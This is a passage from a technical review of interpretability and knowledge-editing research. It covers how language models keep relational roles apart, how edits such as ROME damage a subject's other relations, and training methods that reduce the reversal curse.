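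If order determines which items belong together, it could also override a stated role. Suppose a policy names the payer and then the regulator for each of 20 drugs, but reverses them for one. A model that relied only on order would confuse the two for that drug. GPT-4 appears to treat the first item in a triple as the subject, which would fit this prediction.

The most thorough test of the order account shows that it is incomplete. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They ran a model on two texts and copied the vector at the end of one question into the other run, just before the model looked up its answer. They designed the texts so that different mechanisms would lead to different answers. In this example, each text lists four people and the food or drink that each one loves:

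| Text | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receives the vector | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Supplies the vector | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The model should answer "jam" if the copied vector means "the second pair", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

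All three mechanisms contributed. In lists of 20 groups, order dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The order signal was blurred there and often led to a neighbouring group, while the other two mechanisms pointed to a single item. For Gemma 2 2B, a formula that combined all three matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Order alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

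Models may rely more on order in long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between the groups, the mechanism that looks up the name weakened. The order signal had slightly more influence but became less precise.

These results suggest that when a policy covers many drugs, a model asked for one drug's payer is more likely to name the payer of a neighbouring drug than the regulator of the right one. That error would confuse drugs rather than roles. The evidence is limited because the formula compares only items that fill the same slot, such as all the drinks, and so leaves out confusion between slots. No published study appears to have tested the policy with one reversed entry, or to have tested a large model on ordinary text in which the order conflicts with a stated role.

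### Changing a role directly

McCoy and colleagues came closer to editing a role itself. They approximated GPT-OSS-20b's vectors with a formula that multiplies a vector for each word, f, by a vector for its role, r:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in f by every number in r, so the same word gives a different result in a different role. W and b convert the sum into a vector of the right size. When the researchers replaced the model's own vectors for an input with these approximations, its behaviour changed little. They could also alter one role at a time. After they changed "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

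This shows that a fairly recent model uses information about roles, at least grammatical ones. The model also turned active sentences into passive ones with 94% accuracy, which requires changing the order of the participants without changing who did what. However, paying and licensing differ in meaning, and an insurer that pays and an agency that licenses can both be the grammatical subject, so grammatical role alone doesn't distinguish them.

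Training can also lead a model to tie a role to particular words. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) trained small models to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB, in which A and B stand for arbitrary words. In some training sets, each word appeared only as A or only as B. Models trained this way on 100 words and two patterns did well on familiar examples but failed when the A and B words were swapped. Models trained on a larger vocabulary did well on the swapped words, even if each word had appeared only as A or only as B in training.

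To test whether the model represented the pattern abstractly, Li and Webb replaced the average vector for one role with the average vector for the other and counted how often the model switched patterns. With 100 words, it switched in 5% of cases after training on two patterns and in 95% after training on ten. These positions in a pattern are much simpler than the roles of payer or regulator. But an agency that training texts nearly always present as a regulator is like a word that always appeared as A, so a model might misread a document in which that agency pays for a drug. Large models train on far more varied text, which should reduce this risk, though perhaps less for organisations that few texts mention.

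## Editing studies of whether one relation can be changed alone

Changing a model's vectors while it processes a prompt affects only its answer to that prompt. To change what the model has learned, researchers make a knowledge edit, a small change to the weights meant to alter one fact and leave the rest alone. If an edit can change a drug's payer in the model without changing the regulator, the model must store the two facts at least partly separately. If the regulator changes too, the cause could be how the model stores the facts or how the researchers edited them.

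### How ROME edits a fact

ROME (Meng et al., 2022), the basis of many later methods, changes one matrix, W, in one MLP layer. An MLP layer multiplies a vector by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by W. ROME treats W as a lookup table that turns a key (the vector entering W) into a value (the vector leaving it).

Suppose the model has learned that insurer I pays for drug D, and an editor wants it to answer J instead. ROME takes three steps:

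1. It runs text containing D through the model and records the key at the last token of the drug's name. It averages this key, k\*, over several random opening phrases.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model continue "D is paid for by" with J. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "D is a".
3. It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

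The smallest such change is

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)aᵀ, where a = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which is called a rank-one change. For any other key k, it shifts the layer's output by

(aᵀk)(v\* − Wk\*)

Every key therefore gets the same shift, scaled by aᵀk, which is 1 for k\*. If C were the identity matrix and all keys had the same length, aᵀk would be the cosine similarity between k and k\*. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found average similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 between keys for different wordings of one fact, and about 0.04 between keys for different subjects. In this simplified case, a reworded question about D would get about 90% of the shift, and a question about another drug would get about 4%.

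The relation has almost no influence on the key. In a left-to-right model, the vector at D cannot depend on later words, so "D is paid for by" and "D is licensed by" have the same key. The relation affects the edit only through the prompt used to find v\*. After the edit, the layer adds the same shift at D whether the question is about payment or licensing, so only later layers can make the shift affect one answer and not the other.

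### New York as a colour

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited 1,683 facts one at a time and measured the damage. In their example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York instead of Paris may answer "New York" when asked for the tower's colour.

The table shows their results for GPT-J. The first column gives the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the old one. The other two show how often it assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the new object, for questions about another subject, such as the Louvre, and for questions about another relation of the same subject.

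| Method | New fact | Other subject | Other relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 20.9% | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 80.3% | 11.9% |
| MEMIT | 99.6% | 81.4% | 25.8% |
| PMET | 99.4% | 81.5% | 27.7% |

MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, and PMET is a later variant of it. The paper also gives 17.4% for MEMIT on other relations, but this is probably a copying error, because the same figure appears in its results for Llama 3.

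The edits hardly affected other subjects, as the similarity of the keys would predict, but they badly damaged other relations. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% on questions about other relations, compared with 3.3% for the true answer. These are extreme cases of borrowed answers, because the new object is the wrong type of answer, such as a city in response to a question about colour.

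Wang and colleagues trace the problem to attention. They copied the outputs of MLP and attention layers from an edited model into an unedited one, using prompts that contained the edited fact followed by a question about another subject. Copying six layers of MLP outputs lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.6 percentage points, and copying six layers of attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.7, compared with 5.3 for the whole edit. ROME had changed only an early MLP layer, but much of the harm passed through attention heads in the middle and upper layers.

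These heads gave too much attention to the last token of the edited subject. On questions about other relations, the overall change in attention correlated at 0.62 with the probability of the wrong answer. The largest change in a single head predicted errors better than the sum of the changes across all heads.

A correlation doesn't show that attention causes the errors, so they also replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the original model. In one test, this multiplied the probability of the right answer by about eight and reduced that of the wrong answer by 90%. In the other, it multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 1.3 and reduced that of the wrong answer by 54%. The edited model's parameters apparently still held the tower's true colour, but the edit had kept the model from using it.

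Their repair adds a penalty to the search for v\*, applied only to heads that would give the subject more attention than any head in the same layer did before the edit. With ROME on GPT-J, the penalty raised the score for other relations from 11.9% to 27.8%, still far below the 79.7% measured before editing. On Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 29.4% to 47.7%, compared with 92.7% before editing. Success on reworded versions of the new fact fell by about three points in both models.

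### Other tests of the same subject

The Eiffel Tower test compares only two possible answers. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) let the model write its answer and checked whether it contained the right name. The relation specificity measure in their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether an edit leaves the subject's unrelated facts unchanged. For instance, giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not change who his mother is.

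The test included only facts the model had answered correctly before the edit, so a perfect method would score 100%. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.6% and MEMIT 39.1%. MEND, which trains a second network to turn ordinary training updates into local edits, scored 34.4%. It doesn't use ROME's lookup keys, so those keys can't be the only cause of the problem.

A model can fail this benchmark without repeating the entity inserted by the edit. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures, drawn from all their tests, of LLaMA edited with ROME. In 45% of them, the model avoided answering, for example by writing "unknown". In 34.5%, it named a wrong entity or wrote unrelated text, and in the rest it gave the answer from before the edit. They did not count how often the wrong entity was the inserted one.

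Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. When Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, LLaMA's average score over all the tests was 29 points higher than with ROME. GPT-3, which they tested only this way, scored 73% to 100% on relation specificity, depending on the set of facts.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the model's internal vectors instead of its weights whenever a detector classifies a prompt as concerning the edited fact. The method had the best overall score of those compared on one standard benchmark, but on 120 edits from RippleEdits its relation specificity was only 32% with GPT-2 XL and 33% with Llama 2 7B. ROME scored 27% and 53%, respectively. Putting the edit in the prompt scored 39% and 86%, so Llama 2 could usually keep the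 relations apart when the new fact was in its prompt.

### Popular answers

Some facts are more vulnerable to damage than others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and called a fact popular if many other facts shared its object. They trained four recent models on false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and retested facts that the models had previously answered correctly.

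After an update, all four models were more likely to get popular facts wrong than less popular ones. Models usually have more trouble learning and retaining rare facts, but Zhang and colleagues counted only facts that the models had already answered correctly. Updating a popular fact also tended to cause errors on more of the other facts, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Errors appeared even five links away from the updated fact.

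Similar names explain few of the errors. When the updated subject and the affected entity had nearly identical names, 64% of the tested facts became wrong, compared with about 36% overall, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total. Similarly named health agencies could still be at particular risk.

A large national insurer is the answer to many questions about who pays, so facts about it would count as popular. If the pattern holds for these facts, updating one drug's payer could damage the model's knowledge of other drugs with the same insurer. The study used fine-tuning rather than a ROME-style edit, with 150 question-and-answer pairs for each new fact. It measured whether an answer became wrong, but not whether the wrong answer named an entity with another role.

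Training the model to keep its original behaviour on a few popular facts reduced the damage. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average share of known facts that the model then got wrong fell from 79.8% to 68.0%. Using rare facts instead lowered it to 71.6%, and using random ones lowered it to 74.7%.

### Editing the relation

An edit can also change the relation between two entities while keeping the entities the same. For example, Parag Agrawal went from being Twitter's chief technology officer to its chief executive in 2021. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce RaKE, a benchmark of 21,919 edits.

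The benchmark expresses each edit in two ways. To change Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila, an editor can make the model answer "Manila" when asked for Lyon's twin city. The editor can instead make the model complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city", and stop it from doing so for Lyon and Beirut. Logically, the two edits should have the same result.

The table shows how often GPT-J preferred the intended answer after each kind of edit. The MEMIT figures come from *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team. Most of the follow-up's other figures match those of the first paper, so it isn't an independent check.

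| Method | What was edited | Question about the city | Question about the relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | The city | 99.99% | 91.4% |
| ROME | The relation | 31.0% | 100% |
| MEMIT | The city | 99.9% | 92.4% |
| MEMIT | The relation | 18.9% | 100% |

Relation edits had little effect on the city the model named. Wang and colleagues measured 21% for unedited GPT-J on similar facts, which suggests that even the 31.0% is a small change.

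High scores on the relation question are weak evidence that edits to the city carry over to the relation. ROME scored 91.4%, but the average difference in probability behind that score was only 0.13 percentage points. Another method, tested on GPT-2 XL, changed the city in just 30% of cases and still scored 83% on the relation, so a model probably gets a high score with or without a successful edit. The question's wording is also unnatural, since "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" has many reasonable endings.

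To find where GPT-2 XL handles relations, the team used causal tracing on 1,207 facts. They added noise to the vectors for the words that state the relation, which lowered the probability of the right answer. They then restored one internal vector at a time:

effect = P(answer, one vector restored) − P(answer, nothing restored)

Earlier work that added noise to the subject had pointed mainly to MLP layers. When noise was added to the relation instead, the middle attention layers also had a large effect, and blocking attention between about layers 10 and 20 changed the results considerably. Both papers conclude that attention layers also store relational knowledge, and the second argues that models store relations and entities separately.

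The tracing shows that a fact depends on more than one MLP layer, but it is weaker evidence about where the fact is stored. Attention has to carry the words "twin city" to the position where the model answers, so restoring attention would help even if attention stored nothing. The attention heads that probing found to read mainly from the relation's words could also be carrying those words without storing the fact.

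### Several edits to one subject

When a drug changes hands, an editor may need to update its manufacturer, payer and regulator together. ROME-style methods handle this badly because all three edits have the same key. Suppose that the payer edit needs the value v₁ and the regulator edit needs v₂. The new matrix would have to satisfy

Wk = v₁ and Wk = v₂

which is impossible unless the two values are equal. If an editor makes both changes at once by minimising the squared error, the result is the average, (v₁ + v₂)/2. If the editor makes them in turn, the second replaces the value that the first one wrote.

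Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether one relation can be changed alone in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, using a benchmark averaging 4.9 facts per subject. The editing methods ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits in a series concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. Duan and colleagues then varied only whether the first and last edits shared a subject, and the first edit was much less likely to survive when the subject was shared. The key vectors for two facts about the same subject had a similarity close to 1, as expected.

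A method called MEMIT-Merge avoids the contradiction by searching for a single value that gives the right answer for every relation. Liu and colleagues found that it works well when a question repeats the wording of the edit but often fails when a user phrases the question as an instruction. They explain the failures by comparing two distances. The tolerance, R, is how much random noise can be added to the value before accuracy falls below 90%. The deviation, D, is how far a change of wording moves the edit's output. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average R was 92.9 for a single edit but only 23.3 for a joint one. The average D was 26.1, just over the tolerance of a joint edit.

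They attribute the drop in R to the relations' competing requirements for the value. The adjustments that different relations required were nearly at right angles to each other. This is only weak evidence that the model keeps answers to different relations in separate directions of the subject's vector, because unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles anyway. If the model does keep them separate, it should be possible in principle to edit one relation without changing the others.

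The paper's own method, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix, which lowers D to 17.4, and searches for the value using several wordings of each fact. The table gives the share of edited facts that models recalled when the question was phrased as an instruction.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 35.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 34.3% |
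| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 87.3% |

RoSE largely avoids the collision, but an editor has to make all the changes to a subject in one batch. RoSE also did far worse on facts taken from long conversations, with overall F1 scores of 21.9 and 24.5.

These results show that a model can learn several new facts about a subject, but not that it can change one fact and keep the rest. Liu and colleagues argue that RoSE does not need C because the keys of different subjects barely overlap. The small overlap would protect facts about other drugs when D's payer is edited, but not the fact about D's regulator, which shares a key with D's payer. Someone editing the model could perhaps include the existing regulator in the batch as if it were a new fact, but they would have to do the same for every fact they wanted to keep.

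### Edits from the other end

An edit should also hold when someone asks about the converse relation. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* with a benchmark called BAKE, and a later revision added newer models. For example, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the model should answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England and "yes" when asked whether England's capital is Paris.

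The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Xu and colleagues removed items for which the unedited model already gave the new answer, so that model would score zero on both reverse tests. WISE stores edits in added weights, and IKE puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Same direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
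| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, did little better, scoring 0.3% with ROME and 9.0% with WISE on the open questions. Most methods left the probability of the new answer unchanged or lowered it. The yes-or-no scores are higher, but an edit that made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question would also raise them.

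This resembles the reversal curse, except that the edited fact conflicts with one the model has already learned, such as that London is the capital of England. A model trained on facts about an invented film director has no earlier answer to replace. Even with IKE, most of the wrong answers were the original ones.

ROME's design makes the failure almost inevitable because the edit takes effect where the text mentions Paris. The reverse question mentions only England, and the edit changes the output for England's key very little. In the drug example, an edited model could name J as D's payer and still list D among the drugs that payer I pays for. Guo and colleagues propose to avoid this in masked diffusion models by writing the edit under keys from both sides of the statement.

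### Faults of the method or of the model

The main objection to using these studies as evidence about relational roles is that the edit itself may cause the confusion seen afterwards. ROME changes whatever the model computes at D, so it can damage D's other relations even if the unedited model keeps them separate.

Several results support this objection. Restoring the original attention weights recovered much of the lost knowledge, and models distinguished relations much better when the new fact was in the prompt. Edits also make facts stronger than ordinary training usually does. After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 99%, while the unedited model gave true answers to comparable questions a probability of only 6% to 9%. The drop from 98% to 1% when a question reverses an edit is also far larger than the gap Calderon and colleagues found between the two directions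 in unedited GPT-5.

Where an edit works is also weak evidence of where the model stores the fact. Cao and colleagues cite Hase and others, who found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. In Cao and colleagues' own analysis of four methods, successful edits promoted the new answer mainly through attention in the middle and later layers, even when the edits were made to early MLP layers.

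But the method cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of edit can have different results in different models. Kim and colleagues made 50 edits to each of several small models that they had trained on invented families. Each edit fine-tuned a single MLP layer to replace a woman's husband. Almost all the edits succeeded. Models that had learned to reverse facts in training also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father, while the other models almost never did.

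The models that succeeded had a particular internal structure. Kim and colleagues could score whether relation r holds between a subject s and an object o with one matrix per relation:

score = sᵀM_r o

The formula sᵀM_r o equals oᵀM_rᵀs, so the transposed matrix represents the converse relation. In a model that could reverse facts, the formula identified the right relative more than 95% of the time at the best layer, while guessing would be right a third of the time. The better the formula worked in a model, the more widely edits to that model generalized (R² = 0.94).

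A payer edit needs a different result, because it should carry over to "is paid for by" without changing "is licensed by". Encouragingly, the models with this structure also preserved unrelated facts better. But they had only about 206 million weights and were trained only on tidy statements about families. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models have the same structure. In other unedited models, Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that the two directions of a fact are stored separately.

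Comparing relations within one subject would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could edit a drug's payer and then ask for its regulator and its manufacturer, both of which are organisations. If the edit disrupts everything connected with the drug, both answers should get worse by about the same amount. If the model stores paying and regulating together, the regulator answer should get worse than the manufacturer answer. These studies average their scores for other relations, so they cannot show this difference.

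## Training methods meant to fix the confusion

Knowledge edits usually fail when someone asks about the edited fact in the reverse direction. Changing how a model is trained might fix many facts at once, in both directions. Most of the research concerns recall, where the reversal curse is a clear problem to solve. Fewer studies train models to identify roles correctly when reading, and they rarely test relations that were absent from training.

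### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. In the backward copy, "I pays for D" becomes "D for pays I". The model still predicts each token from the ones before it, but the backward copy trains it to predict I after D.

Reversing every word also reverses the names. In one example, Tom Cruise's mother becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which does little to prepare a model to answer "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". One version of the method therefore uses a program to find names, and keeps the words within each name in their usual order. Another version, which takes less computation, cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the segments.

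In an artificial task, the model learned statements such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42", with half of the pairs stated in both directions, and was then tested on the missing direction for the other half. Ordinary training scored 0%. With five-word names, training on text reversed word by word scored 2%, and keeping each name whole during the reversal raised the score to 100%.

To test reverse training on real facts, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights. Reverse training used one trillion tokens in both directions. One ordinary model was trained forwards on two trillion tokens, which took the same amount of computing, and another on only the same one trillion. The table gives the share of questions about celebrities and their parents that each model answered correctly at least once in ten tries, and its average score on nine standard benchmarks.

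| Pretraining | Given the celebrity, name the parent | Given the parent, name the celebrity | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, same computing | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Ordinary, same text | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Reversed, some names kept whole | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| Reversed in random segments | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8 |

Finding names is slow, so the third model kept them whole in only 5% of its reversed text. Even so, when asked to name the celebrity, it was right nearly three times as often as the ordinary models. It still failed on about 90% of those questions, though the models were small and had not been fine-tuned. On the benchmarks, reverse training matched or beat ordinary training on the same text, but ordinary training on twice as much text did better. The method is therefore most useful when text is scarcer than computing power.

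Fine-tuning on invented people gave larger gains. When the training sentences put the name first, Llama 2 7B never recalled a name from its description after ordinary fine-tuning. It succeeded 90% of the time after reverse training with names kept whole, and 99% with random segments. When the description came first, the model recalled it from the name 4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 6% after reverse training with names kept whole, and 70% with random segments. Keeping names whole probably helped so little because the words of the description were still in reverse order.

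Long documents cause another problem. Golovneva and colleagues also used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each starting with the person's name. A model trained with names kept whole recalled the full name 99% of the time when the question gave all six details from the biography, but never when it gave only the date of birth. In the backward copy the name comes last, so the model learns to produce it from all the details together. The same could happen with a coverage policy that names the insurer once, at the top. The model may learn to produce the insurer's name from the whole policy and then fail to answer "Who pays for D?", which supplies only one detail.

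These models also don't seem to learn a general ability to reverse facts. In the fine-tuning experiments, the backward copies contained every fact that the models later had to reverse. Pretraining on reversed text gave no extra benefit over ordinary pretraining with the same amount of computing. When names were kept whole during fine-tuning, the score for recalling names was 78% after reversed pretraining and 85% after ordinary pretraining. The main comparison doesn't include a model with reversed pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, which would show whether the ability carries over to new facts.

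### Filling in blanks

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, changed what the model had to predict but kept the training text the same. They used GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Because the model and data are the same in both cases, any large difference in results should come from the training objective.

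Llama models can't fill in blanks this way, because each position attends only to earlier ones. Lv and colleagues adapted them with a method called BICO, which lets positions attend in both directions during fine-tuning. The difficulty is that Llama's positional encoding has only ever dealt with tokens behind the current one. For a token at position n, seen from position m, BICO therefore uses the offset

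−|n − m|

so that a token three places ahead looks to the model like one three places behind. BICO hides 15% of the tokens in about half of the training steps and uses next-token prediction in the rest. Afterwards, the model generates text from left to right as usual.

The table gives exact-match accuracy on invented people whose names came first in training.

| Model | Objective | Given the name | Given the description |
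| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM 2B | Filling in blanks | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM 10B | Filling in blanks | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0% |
| Llama 7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama 13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0% |
| Llama 13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

This is strong evidence that next-token prediction contributes to the reversal curse. But BICO made little difference when the description came first in training. It raised the probability of the right description, but the model still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suggest that one name can have many descriptions, which makes it hard for the model to select the right one. The same difficulty would arise if someone asked what an insurer pays for, since it may cover thousands of drugs, whereas "who pays for D?" has few right answers.

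BICO produced small gains on other tasks. After training on ordinary maths problems, Llama 7B solved 6.5% of reversed ones with BICO and 5.3% without it. In a translation test with 100 phrases, it got 69 right with BICO and 63 without it when translating in the direction opposite to training.

### Masked fine-tuning

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, achieved a similar effect without changing the model's attention. They put a copy of the text with hidden words in the prompt and train the model to write out the original. For the sentence "Insurer I pays for drug D", one training example could look like this:

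```
Prompt:  Restore the hidden words: "Insurer ___ pays for drug D."
Target:  "Insurer I pays for drug D."
```

The model writes the target from left to right. Before it produces "I", it has already read "pays for drug D" in the prompt, so it learns to name the payer when given the drug. The next pass might hide "D" or most of the sentence. The share of hidden tokens varies at random between 5% and 95%.

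Pan and colleagues tested the method on the invented people from the reversal-curse experiments, on 100 invented biographies and on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. One article describes a mosque in Altadena, California, and a reverse question for it is which mosque was there. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on reverse questions, with LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of similar size, for comparison. The scores measure how many of the right answer's words appeared in the response.

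| Training | Name first | Description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary, with paraphrases in the same order | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Reversed text | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

The results were similar for three other models of 3 to 7 billion weights. In a control experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced the masked text in the prompt with random tokens, and accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. The gain therefore comes from restoring the text and not simply from varied prompts. Masked fine-tuning roughly doubled the computation per step and raised peak memory from 38 to 51 gigabytes, but each step took only about a fifth longer than in ordinary fine-tuning.

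Reverse training did much worse here than in Golovneva and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Pan and colleagues trained the model on a single wording of each fact, and it scored only 64% even on questions in the original order. Paraphrases that change the order of information would be a fairer comparison. On the Wikipedia articles, such paraphrases raised Llama's reverse score to 62.8%, though another model has to write them. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because Pan and colleagues chose the point in training at which each model did best on the test questions.

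### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers questions in both directions may have learned one fact that it can use in either direction, or it may have stored two separate facts. To try to distinguish these possibilities, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary next-token prediction with BERT-style masked training and with Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on reverse questions about facts the models had seen in only one direction.

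| Data | Facts shown in both directions | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | First entity never hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial facts | All but 200 of 20,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 40% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 50% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models given ordinary training scored near 0% on the same tests, although many other facts appeared in both directions. As the last column shows, masking doesn't help if training never hides the entity that answers the reverse question.

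The difference between the two masked methods is harder to interpret. For the nonsense words and the celebrities, masked training used BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and masked fine-tuning used Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion, so the gap could come from the models as much as from the methods. The 45% for invented celebrities is also far below Pan and colleagues' scores on the same kind of data. Model size can't explain this, since their model with 3 billion weights scored 93%. Part of the difference may come from their more lenient scoring and their choice of the best point in training.

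Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model must be trained to predict an item before it can supply it in the forward direction too. They trained a masked model on facts of the form "A > B" but never hid B. Although B was visible at every training step, the model scored 0% when it had to supply B after "A >". They point out that much fine-tuning scores only the answer and not the question. Fine-tuning a model this way on questions that name a drug and answers that name its payer trains it to name payers but not drugs.

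To see how the models stored the two directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared internal vectors from the MLP layers, taken at the point where the model had to give its answer. If both directions were stored in one entry, the vectors for a fact and its reverse should be close. They remained far apart in both kinds of model. This only suggests separate storage, because the two vectors lead to different answers and would probably differ even if both answers came from a shared entry.

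A second test looked for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. For each fact, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for the reverse fact, and separately the vector for some other fact:

Δ_reverse = v(fact) − v(reverse of the fact)

Δ_other = v(fact) − v(another fact)

They then trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The probe could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact with masked fine-tuning, and with masked training it mostly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same entity. The models apparently do not use a single, simple shift to reverse all facts.

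Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a model storing the two directions of a fact as separate entries. But their test covers only linear structure, so a model could still connect the two directions by a systematic non-linear rule. They also accept that a model that answers correctly in both directions has learned the reverse fact in terms of its behaviour, however it stores it.

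The two-entry account fits the theory of masked diffusion models, in which the weights from A to B and from B to A are separate and need not be linked.

Another of Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests fits the simplest version of the theory less well. They trained models on "femp are more dangerous than glon", then gave them the false statement "glon are more dangerous than ___". A model with only a link from "glon" to "femp" would fill the blank with "femp". None of the models did, and the same was true for the artificial facts. This agrees with Guo, Mao and Guo's finding that diffusion models combine the entity with the relation before they retrieve an answer. The result is encouraging for relational roles because it suggests that masked training can teach a model to answer "D is paid for by" without also teaching it that D pays for I.

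But training in both directions doesn't always remove the fault. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues observed that diffusion models also show the reversal curse, despite being trained bidirectionally. The perfect score on Coda-Forno and colleagues' artificial data doesn't show what happens when a model has never seen the converse of a relation, because every relation in that data appeared in both directions for other facts.

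### Adding the model's own inferences

Models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to improve fine-tuning. Before training, they asked a model to write down inferences from the training texts, then added them to the data.

The method had a local and a global version. In the local version, the model received one sentence at a time and was told to rephrase it and write other statements that follow from it. The prompt included a solved example, in which "trillips are taller than zax" led to "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, the model received the whole training set and one target document, and had to work out what followed from combining them.

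Gemini 1.5 Flash answered almost no questions about the invented celebrities correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on the enlarged data brought it close to the near-perfect score it achieved with the facts in the prompt. On comparisons between nonsense words, fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked even better than putting the facts in the prompt. On the larger system of 110 categories, it also improved answers to reworded questions that required no reversal. Questions about categories with only one fact in the training data remained difficult.

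Splitting documents into single sentences increased the benefit. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that if "I pays for D" comes just before "D is paid for by I" in the same document, the model can predict the second sentence from the first and learns little from it. When the sentences are separate training examples, the model can't do this and has to store the fact.

Like reverse training, this method adds the reversed facts to the training data, so the model is trained on each reversal it will later have to make. Ma and colleagues' identity statements do not state the reversed facts. This method also has the advantage of producing ordinary sentences with the proper converse relation, such as "D is paid for by I" instead of "D for pays I". The main risk is that a model could misread a role when it writes an inference and then learn the mistake. Lampinen and colleagues tested only two sizes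 of one Gemini model, mostly with nonsense words, and scored answers by which of several options the model gave the highest probability.

### Training models to read roles

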